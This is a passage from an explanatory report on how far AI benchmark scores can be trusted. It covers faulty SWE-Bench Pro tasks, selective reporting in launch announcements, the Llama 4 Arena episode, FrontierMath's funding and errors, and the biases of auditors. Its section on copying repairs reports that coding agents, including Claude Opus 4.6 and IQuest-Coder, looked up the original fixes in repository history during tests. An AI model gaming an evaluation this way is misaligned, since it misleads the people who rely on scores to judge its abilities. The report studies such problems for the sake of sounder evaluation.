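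Nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth. If 10% of them were also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the public set. The true figure could also be lower, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that a filter had already marked as suspicious, which may have made them more likely to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they call a sound task broken.

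Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, had already audited Pro in May. VentureBeat reports that it drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each repair solved the problem. By that standard, Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong repairs and rejected 24% of correct ones. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

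The random sample avoids the selection problem in OpenAI's audits, but it contains only 30 tasks. If a faulty test rejects every correct repair, the 24% error rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The results also depend on the judge model, and Datacurve had an interest in the outcome. Morph adds the two error rates and concludes that the tests misgraded about a third of all attempts. However, VentureBeat's wording suggests that one rate is a share of wrong repairs and the other a share of correct ones. If so, the rates cannot be added, and the overall error rate lies between 8.5% and 24%.

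### How models pass broken tasks

A model that scores 80.3% on 731 tasks passes 587 and fails 144. If 200 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 200 − 144 = 56 of them, even if it solved every sound task. With the engineers' count of 249, the minimum is 105.

Lenient tests explain some of this, since a model can easily pass a task whose tests check too little. They were the main fault in 4.1% of the public set (about 30 tasks) according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% (about 69) according to the engineers. The table assumes that the model passed all of these tasks and shows how many other broken tasks it must also have passed. The last column uses a later score of 89.9%, which Morph lists for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

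| | Score of 80.3% | Score of 89.9% |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-assisted review (200 broken)** | | |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 126 |
| Not explained by lenient tests, at least | 26 of 170 | 96 of 170 |
| **Engineers (249 broken)** | | |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 105 | 175 |
| Not explained by lenient tests, at least | 36 of 180 | 106 of 180 |

At a score of 80.3%, correct guesses could account for the remaining passes. The model would have to guess the unstated requirement in 15–20% of these tasks, which seems possible when the requirement is an obvious function name or follows the project's conventions. At 89.9%, it would have to guess correctly in more than half of them. These are minimum rates, and they rise with every sound task the model fails.

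The last column may not apply to the 89.9%. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the same day that Scale released a revised version of Pro, and may have tested the model on the revised tasks.

Some of the tasks may also be less broken than the reviewers thought. Datacurve's figures also suggest this. If the tests rejected 24% of all correct repairs, a perfect model would score only 76%, but the best score was already 80.3%. Either the true rejection rate is lower, which is possible given the small sample, or the best models can often predict what the hidden tests require.

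Memory would give them that knowledge. Scale's private tasks offer a rough check, because their code has never been public. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scores 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the private one. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the private projects may be harder, so the gap does not measure how much memory contributed.

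OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing its verdict on each task, which Ganhotra notes it has not done for either benchmark. With those verdicts, outsiders could check which broken tasks a model passed and read its attempts to see whether they used information missing from the prompt.

### Copying the repair during the test

An agent can also look up the answer, as IQuest-Coder did on Verified. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that Pro had the same weakness, which CAIS fixed for its own runs.

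According to Morph, a user of mini-swe-agent, a simple scaffold for such tests, reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited the history in 21 of 100 Pro tasks. Datacurve marked Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as having cheated in this way on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, but did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The maintainers of mini-swe-agent closed the user's report within a week. The top three entries on Scale's public leaderboard come from mini-swe-agent runs, and Scale has not said whether they used the corrected version.

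As with BrowseComp, the rate of copying need not match how much it inflates the score. In CAIS's setup, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly more than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. CAIS and Anthropic used different scaffolds, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that Anthropic's published figure depended on copying.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, removed its selection of Pro tasks from its index of coding agents because of copying. It did so in June 2026, before OpenAI's retraction, and added DeepSWE. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored only 31 on the Pro tasks, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests.

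DeepSWE was used for four months before another benchmark, FrontierCode, replaced it in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. FrontierCode's current tasks are not public. Agents may use the internet, but an attempt scores zero if checks find that the agent looked up the original fix.

### What the benchmarks' makers have changed

Scale AI had begun correcting Pro before the July audit. It removed some outdated tests in February 2026, including tests that passed only if the year was 2025, according to notes in its *SWE-Bench Pro* repository.

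SWE-Bench Pro's revised public set, V2, came out in September. According to Morph's summary of Scale's documentation, it has 642 validated tasks from 11 projects. The agent works offline, and the harness grades its code in a fresh environment.

V2 has 89 fewer tasks than the original, but OpenAI's reviewers judged 200 to 249 broken. If all 642 tasks in V2 come from the original set, at least 111 of those judged broken are still there, and Scale must have repaired them or considered them sound. Scale reports that the reference patches pass all 642 tasks. That rules out tests that nobody can pass, but it would not reveal a fault like the one in pylint-4551, where the reference patch passes because its authors chose the function name that the tests use.

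The SWE-bench website still describes Verified as a human-validated subset "for reliable evaluation" and says that annotators checked every task for a clear description and correct tests. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in 82 tasks that had passed that check.

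## How results are selected and reported

Even with a sound test and an uncontaminated model, a benchmark result can be misleading, because someone chooses how to run the test, which results to publish and what to compare them with. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), notes that outright fraud is rare and that AI companies' specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct. But a table of correct scores can still mislead readers about which model is better.

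### How large a lead has to be

Some differences between scores are due to chance. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. If two models with this score take independent tests, the standard error of the gap between them is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. Their scores must therefore differ by 1.96 × 2.5, or about 5 points, for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

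Rival models usually answer the same questions, and an auditor can use this to detect smaller differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models item by item. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 items right and model B gets 380:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 350 | 50 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 70 |

On 420 of the 500 items, the models are either both right or both wrong, so only the other 80 affect the gap between their scores. Scoring each item as +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise gives an average of 0.04, which is A's lead of 4 points. Its standard error is √((80/500 − 0.04²)/500), or 1.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points, so A is probably better. If the auditor had treated the two scores as independent, the interval would have run from about −1 to 9 points and included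 zero.

The gain depends on how closely the models agree on which questions are hard. If r is the correlation between their results on individual items, the standard error of the gap is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

If the two models' item scores have a correlation of r = 0.5, the lead needed for statistical significance on 500 items falls from 5 points to about 3.5. This calculation requires item-level results for both models, but a launch announcement normally gives only the totals.

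The basic formula also assumes the questions are unrelated. MGSM, a maths test, has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of only 250 problems. A model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in others. When Miller accounted for this for an Anthropic model, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, the standard error tripled.

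### Choices in launch announcements

Developers have dozens of benchmarks to choose from. Chan points out that OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to present Claude 3, and wonders whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude on the other four. The omission does not prove that it did, but choosing which results to publish can have a large effect. If two equally good models each have an even chance of winning on any of ten benchmarks, a developer who publishes only the six results most favourable to its model has an 83% chance of showing it ahead on at least four of them.

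Giving one model more computing time also distorts a comparison. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU using chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to Chan, the rival models in the table did not use this method. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, compared with 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus. That gap of 0.4 points could be due to chance, because two independently tested models would need to differ by about 0.8 points on a test as large as MMLU to make chance an unlikely explanation. The published gap of 1.9 points, however, looks like a clear lead. OpenAI's caption mentioned the prompting method but did not make clear that the other models had not used it.

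Agents similarly score higher with a better scaffold or a larger budget. A developer could run its own model with generous limits on cost and turns, then compare the result with the lower of Scale AI's two SWE-Bench Pro scores for GPT-5.

Developers often copy rivals' scores instead of running the tests themselves. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it compared the model with results OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. Opus led by 84.9% to 67% on HumanEval, a programming test. But OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan found scores for both models. Anthropic noted in a footnote that others had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan also found Opus slightly better in everyday use, so Anthropic may have been right that Opus was the better model, even though its comparison was weak evidence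 for that.

Different versions of a benchmark can be mistaken for the same test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that a 99.4% score for GPT-5 labeled "MATH" came from MATH-500, a version with a tenth as many problems. Scale AI revised the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro without changing the benchmark's name. The ranking site Arena also reorganized its agent results into six indexes in November 2026, renaming one measure and retiring another, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. Readers who compare scores from before and after such a change may mistake the change for progress.

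Chan adds that companies very often emphasize in-house benchmarks, which outsiders cannot rerun. In one in-house evaluation, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped experts and students with five stages of planning a biological weapon, and reported no statistically significant effect. It treated the stages as five separate tests and made the significance threshold for each five times stricter, a standard protection against false positives. But the stages are parts of a single task, and Chan reports that adding them together gives a statistically significant benefit for people with some expertise. OpenAI's method made the model look less dangerous. Chan could criticize the method because OpenAI had published the results for each stage, not just its conclusion.

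### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by user votes instead of using an answer key. A user types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by d points should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. The expected win rate is 64% for a 100-point lead and about 51% for a 10-point lead.

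Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. In a post quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Meta's head of generative AI announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the arena, which put it in second place. The downloadable Maverick was a different version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the experimental version dropped to fifth when the arena adjusted for the length and formatting of responses, which suggests that voters had partly rewarded its style.

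heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But Meta had not told readers that the result did not apply to the freely available model. The arena's operator, LMArena, responded in a statement reproduced by Willison that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said on a podcast that the released version had no tuning for the arena, "so it's further down".

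Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. A table compiled this way doesn't describe any model that people can use, even if each score is accurate. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives a less flattering comparison, ranking Maverick 15th of 101 models at its release on Epoch's own capability index.

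### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reported in late April 2025 that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the arena in the run-up to Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had tested none. Developers could see how each variant scored and publish only the best result.

The researchers collected random contests from the site and identified the anonymous models by asking each one which company had made it. TechCrunch points out that a model can answer this question incorrectly. But Sara Hooker, one of the paper's senior authors, said that LMArena did not dispute the findings when the team shared them before publication.

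Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because some will receive more favorable votes by chance. Suppose each variant's score has a standard error of 10 points, close to what Singh and colleagues observed in their experiment. On average, the best of two identical variants will score about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

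Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

They also simulated the effect with many variants, but their paper gives inconsistent results. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text.

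In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation doesn't show anything about the real arena, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* chose how much the variants differed. LMArena estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also notes that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the main criticism, because a developer with two identical copies could still publish the one that happened to score higher and move up four places.

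LMArena's 11 points represent only luck, which new votes correct, while the simulation also includes real differences between variants, which remain after new votes. LMArena approves of developers using the arena to find their best model, and if they release that model, its score does reflect voters' preferences. The ranking still favours a company that tested 27 variants over one that tested only one, because the first could pick the variant that best suited the arena's voters. If the company releases a different variant, as Meta did, the score does not apply to the product.

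Singh and colleagues also argue that large companies receive more of the arena's data, which they could use for training. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. LMArena objected that they had put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6%.

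To test the value of this data, the team fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share of arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of prompts in the arena's style. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that arena data helps a model with arena-style prompts, but it does not measure how many points the model would gain from human voters.

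Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the arena, and they disclosed this. Arena has since begun selling evaluations to the companies it ranks, a business that had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

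| Recommendation | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Developers receive the scores of private variants confidentially and can withdraw a variant during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several variants, limited only by the system's capacity |
| Retire commercial and open models at equal rates | Arena lists reasons for retiring a model but sets no equal rates |
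| Choose contests that reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has also made changes that address the Llama 4 case and the role of luck. A company that wants its score listed before the model's general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. Since September 2025, a model that was tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" label until it collects enough new votes after release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena also now publishes the best and worst rank each model could have, given the margins of error.

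These rules would probably prevent a repeat of Meta's mismatch between the tested and released models. But they do not make public how many variants a company tried, so readers still can't tell whether a top score came from one attempt or 30.

### A database of reported scores

Launch announcements and leaderboards present scores in incompatible formats, which makes such practices hard to detect. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, runs two projects to collect scores in one place. The first is a database described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). Each record names the source of a result, the model, the settings and the metric. Contributors can add the model's response to every item, but they can also leave fields blank.

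IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a database of about 230,000 results. Nobody can delete a record or quietly overwrite it, so conflicting scores for the same model stay visible. Scores on what is supposed to be the same test often differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, Hugging Face researchers investigated conflicting MMLU scores for a LLaMA model and concluded that the testers had used different evaluation harnesses.

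The second project, Evaluation Cards, checks how well people have documented these results. Reuel and colleagues took records from Every Eval Ever, which come from evaluation software, leaderboards and volunteers. They added benchmark descriptions that a language model had compiled from papers and websites, and model details from public catalogues. They then matched different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". In June 2026 the collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations.

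The software computes four signals:

| Signal | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the basic settings someone would need to rerun the test |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark contain information, such as its goals and limitations |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries |
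| Comparability | Whether scores from different setups or different reporters diverge by more than 5% of the metric's range |

To assess reproducibility, the June study checked whether the temperature and maximum response length were reported, along with a few more settings for tests of agents. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%.

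Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, so there was no other score to compare it with. In 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) where several organizations had reported results on the same metric, the results diverged by more than the threshold.

### What missing settings do not show

A missing setting means only that the database has no record of it, so these figures do not show that 96.5% of scores are wrong or manipulated. The tester may have used a sensible default without mentioning it, or described the setting in an appendix that the person or program entering the score did not check. Differences in record-keeping could also explain part of the gap between developers and outsiders, since evaluation software saves its settings automatically and a launch table doesn't. The EvalEval Coalition treats a blank field as the absence of a claim rather than an error,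 and the signals are not grades.

A fully documented result can also be misleading. For example, a company could test 27 variants, report one, and disclose every setting of that run without mentioning the other 26.

Many of the single reports behind the 98.2% figure come from independent leaderboards, so the figure does not mean that most scores are unverified claims by developers. In a later version of the collection, the EvalEval Coalition counts 92% of results as third-party and 8% as first-party. Developer-only reporting was most common for agent benchmarks (15.1% in June) and least common for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

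The 51.9% figure needs even more care because it covers only 181 groups. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, 7.2% diverged beyond the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. AIME has 30 questions, so a difference of two answers moves a score by 6.7 points and triggers the warning. Even a large divergence doesn't show which score is wrong, or whether both are right for different settings.

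By November 2026, 78% of the 134,652 results on the website lacked at least one setting that applied to them, a smaller reproducibility gap than before. This may not reflect better reporting, because the collection had grown and the test had changed. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* describes a new test with eight items, some of which apply only to certain kinds of run. A tester can now satisfy the item on how the model chooses its words by giving any one of several settings, not just the temperature.

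The strongest conclusion from the two projects is that outsiders usually lack the information to rerun a test or explain a disagreement. Developers could easily fix much of this by publishing test settings such as temperature and response length limits, which are of little use to competitors, unlike training data.

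## Who audits, and when an audit can be trusted

The people with the best access to a benchmark's items, answer key and results often have a stake in what an audit finds. An auditor's independence depends on several things:

- who pays for the audit
- who chooses the benchmark, items and results to examine
- who controls access to the items, the answer key and the models' responses
- who can delay or block publication
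- who gains or loses from the result

An auditor can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch AI to test its model Grok 4 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, but evidently could not stop Epoch AI from publishing an unflattering result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest problems, although connection errors affected eight of the 48 and generally counted as wrong answers.

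Every kind of auditor lacks something, usually access or distance.

| Auditor | Advantage | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own authors | They have every item and know what each one should test | Errors embarrass them and may upset their funders |
| A competing developer | It has skilled staff, computing power and its own models' full responses | It gains if a test that ranks it low loses credibility |
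| A paid evaluator | It has experience and often gets models before release | It depends on clients for more work |
| An academic group | It can recruit subject experts and sells no models | It often cannot obtain private items or answer keys |
| A public institute | It sells no models and may have legal powers | It may depend on developers' cooperation or be unable to publish confidential material |
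| A journalist | They can publish without a developer's permission | They rarely have the items or the means to rerun a test |

A finding can be correct even if the auditor has a stake in the result. OpenAI's models competed on the coding benchmarks it audited, and Datacurve makes a rival to SWE-Bench Pro, but both reported faults that others can look for. An auditor with no stake may still produce an incomplete audit. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists at Yale and elsewhere check six physics benchmarks. Two core members of the team work at Jump Trading, a trading firm that also supported the research with a gift but has no obvious stake in which model is best at physics.

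The physicists could not get the official solutions to one of the benchmarks, CritPt, so they derived their own. Graded against those solutions with a different grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the challenges before any questions were repaired. Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. Someone with the official solutions could check whether the original grader had rejected correct answers or the physicists' solutions differed from the official ones.

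### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced the *FrontierMath* benchmark on 8 November 2024 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). More than 60 mathematicians had helped write hundreds of new problems, most of which Epoch AI kept secret. No model it tested solved more than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25%. That day, Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time, in a revised version of its paper.

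In January 2025, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided shared online editors to keep the problems from leaking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Journalists had also been misled. The LessWrong post quotes an Ars Technica article from November 2024, which said the problems remained unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

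Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented the organization from disclosing the funding source or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to all the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, so OpenAI could not suppress a low score. But Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor, although it could have told contributors that an AI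 company was paying.

Epoch AI has since updated the original announcement with a conflict-of-interest statement that describes OpenAI's ownership and access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page offers paid access to the programs that check solutions to a later set of unsolved problems, on uniform terms and "not exclusively to any entity".

### What OpenAI could gain from access

Several commenters on LessWrong argued that, even without training on the problems, a developer could run many experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raised the score. OpenAI denied that it had used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

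That test, in April 2025, gave o3 a score of about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version and that the benchmark had changed since then. OpenAI may also have used more computing power or a better scaffold, and may have tested the model on 180 problems, compared with Epoch AI's 290. The lower score shows that buyers could not expect 25% from the released model, but given these differences, it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers.

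The 50 withheld solutions were meant to reveal any advantage from access. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. He argued that a proper test would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. A company with the questions could work out the answers itself or practise on similar problems.

Epoch AI later withheld both the questions and the solutions for some of the hardest problems, which it calls Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro:

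| Problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (OpenAI has all 290 questions) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 (OpenAI has 28 of the 48 questions) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant. On Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage on problems whose solutions OpenAI had is about −4 to 25 points, so a substantial advantage remains possible. On Tier 4, where the withheld problems answer Romer's objection, the model did better on the problems OpenAI never had (exact test, p ≈ 0.07). These results do not suggest that access inflated the score, but the withheld sets are too small to rule it out.

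### FrontierMath's error rate

Epoch AI's own audit of FrontierMath suggested that errors were more common than an earlier check had found. In November 2024, mathematicians reviewed a random sample of problems a second time and found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and began a human review.

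The corrected version appeared on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it addresses errors in 42% of the problems:

| | Original | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 2026 audit found that 147 of the 350 problems needed correction, whereas the rate estimated in 2024 implied about 18. The 2024 sample was random, so selection does not explain the difference. Either the 2024 reviewers missed many errors, or the 2026 audit counted faults that they would have accepted. A typical FrontierMath problem takes an expert hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution can easily miss the same detail the author missed. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems, which gave reviewers a second answer to compare with the key.

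Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose after the correction, but their order stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, so the top model was not from the benchmark's funder.

The size of the rise is less certain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that draws partly on secondary leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4. The lower score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 of these problems and removed seven. If the model had originally failed all 19 and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 29 of 41, or 71%. This best case is still slightly below 72.5%, so different settings or chance probably contributed to the increase.

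An earlier correction shows how the choice of which models to rerun can affect a comparison. In January 2026, Epoch AI repaired the wording of one Tier 4 problem and reran only the models that had scored over 10% on that tier. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved it and gained a point each. The rule saved money and did not name any company, but only models that were already doing well could gain from it.

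Epoch AI could audit every problem because it had written the benchmark. An outside group would have needed OpenAI's permission to examine the problems OpenAI owns. The changelog gives only the numbers of corrected and removed problems, so outsiders cannot check the 42% figure.

### Bias from examining only failures

Many auditors start with the items that models failed, because faults are easiest to find there. Checking only those items can reveal false rejections but not false passes. Suppose a grader passes a model on 60 of 100 items, but eight of the passes and eight of the rejections are wrong. The correct score is still 60, but an auditor who checks only the 40 rejections will find eight mistakes and raise the score to 68.

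Ansari and colleagues did something similar on four of their six benchmarks to save the physicists' time, examining only questions on which the original grader had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all six benchmarks, they attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to faulty questions or solutions, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model.

One of the four was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions that experts wrote to be difficult for AI. The auditors removed 86 of its 202 questions, all from the 98 that Sol had failed in every attempt. Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing those questions was enough to produce the increase, since 47.3% of 202 is about 95.5 correct answers, which is 82% of the remaining 116 questions.

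Even if all the removed questions were faulty, the audit did not cover the other 104, some of which may have wrong answer keys that Sol happened to match. Choosing which questions to audit by one model's failures can also favour that model. Sol gained 31 points on the corrected set, compared with 29 for Claude Fable 5 and 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and part of Sol's larger gain may come from this selection.

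Selecting problems that Sol failed does not explain all the faults the auditors found. Their audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of solids and other condensed matter, covered more than the problems Sol failed. After they repaired 29 problems and removed one, Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

A random sample gives a better estimate of the error rate for a whole benchmark. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review of 200 random tasks from the 1,534 in the development set of BIRD, which tests how well a model turns questions into database queries. The reviewers found errors in 68 tasks, or 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 41%. An update that BIRD's own team had published in November 2025 left 47 of those 68 tasks unchanged, so a benchmark's creators can miss many faults even when they are looking for them.

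An auditor can find false passes only by examining answers that the grader accepted. Xiao and Cai cite UTBoost, a project that added tests to the original SWE-bench and exposed incorrect repairs that the benchmark had accepted. Auditing accepted answers in this way lowers scores, while auditing failures usually raises them.

### Reviewers and auditing models

Auditing agents miss some faults and report others that do not exist. They may also make the same mistakes as the models they judge. If the agents overlook the same special case as a problem's author, an AI-assisted review may not flag the problem, and people who check only the flagged items will not catch the error.

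An auditing model's accuracy also varies with the material. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses BenchMarker, a tool that uses language models to find badly written questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.66 on questions from AI benchmarks but only 0.39 on questions from education. An auditor who tests a tool on one kind of question cannot assume that it works on another.

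AI repairs can introduce new flaws. When three models rewrote items from TruthfulQA, the share with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but BenchMarker found new flaws in 56–68% of the rewritten items. Both counts depend on BenchMarker, which is imperfect, so a human should check a sample of the repairs.

Human experts do not always agree either. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers judged 49 more tasks broken than the review with AI agents did. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were borderline, which made the final scores slightly arbitrary.

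Software can remove this kind of disagreement when a problem calls for a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a later set of 68 problems for which models write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The problems still have to be translated into Lean correctly. AI translated 18 of them, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

### Faults in an audit's own software

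A perturbation audit can compare edits that should change a model's score with edits to format or wording that should not. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tried this on five safety benchmarks with two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and recorded every bug in their own software that could have produced a false conclusion. They sorted the bugs into five types:

| Type of failure | What happened | False impression |
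|---|---|---|
| The edit never reached the scorer | The program changed the labels of answer options, but the scorer wrote its own prompt and ignored the change | The model looks completely unaffected by format |
| The program misread answers | It recognized only 44% of Qwen's answers to TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong | A change in phrasing looks like a change in knowledge |
| The scorer did not follow the benchmark's method | On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, it treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice | Mistral's score of 99% looks like near-perfect fairness, but meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype |
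| The program separated matching results | It resampled scores on the original and edited items independently | The margins of error are unreliable |
| The metric did not suit the benchmark | BBQ tests whether a model treats social groups alike, but the metric rewarded models whose answers changed with the group | A fair model makes the benchmark look broken |

Li and colleagues introduced one bug while repairing another. Their metric was

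R = A / max(F, W, 0.01)

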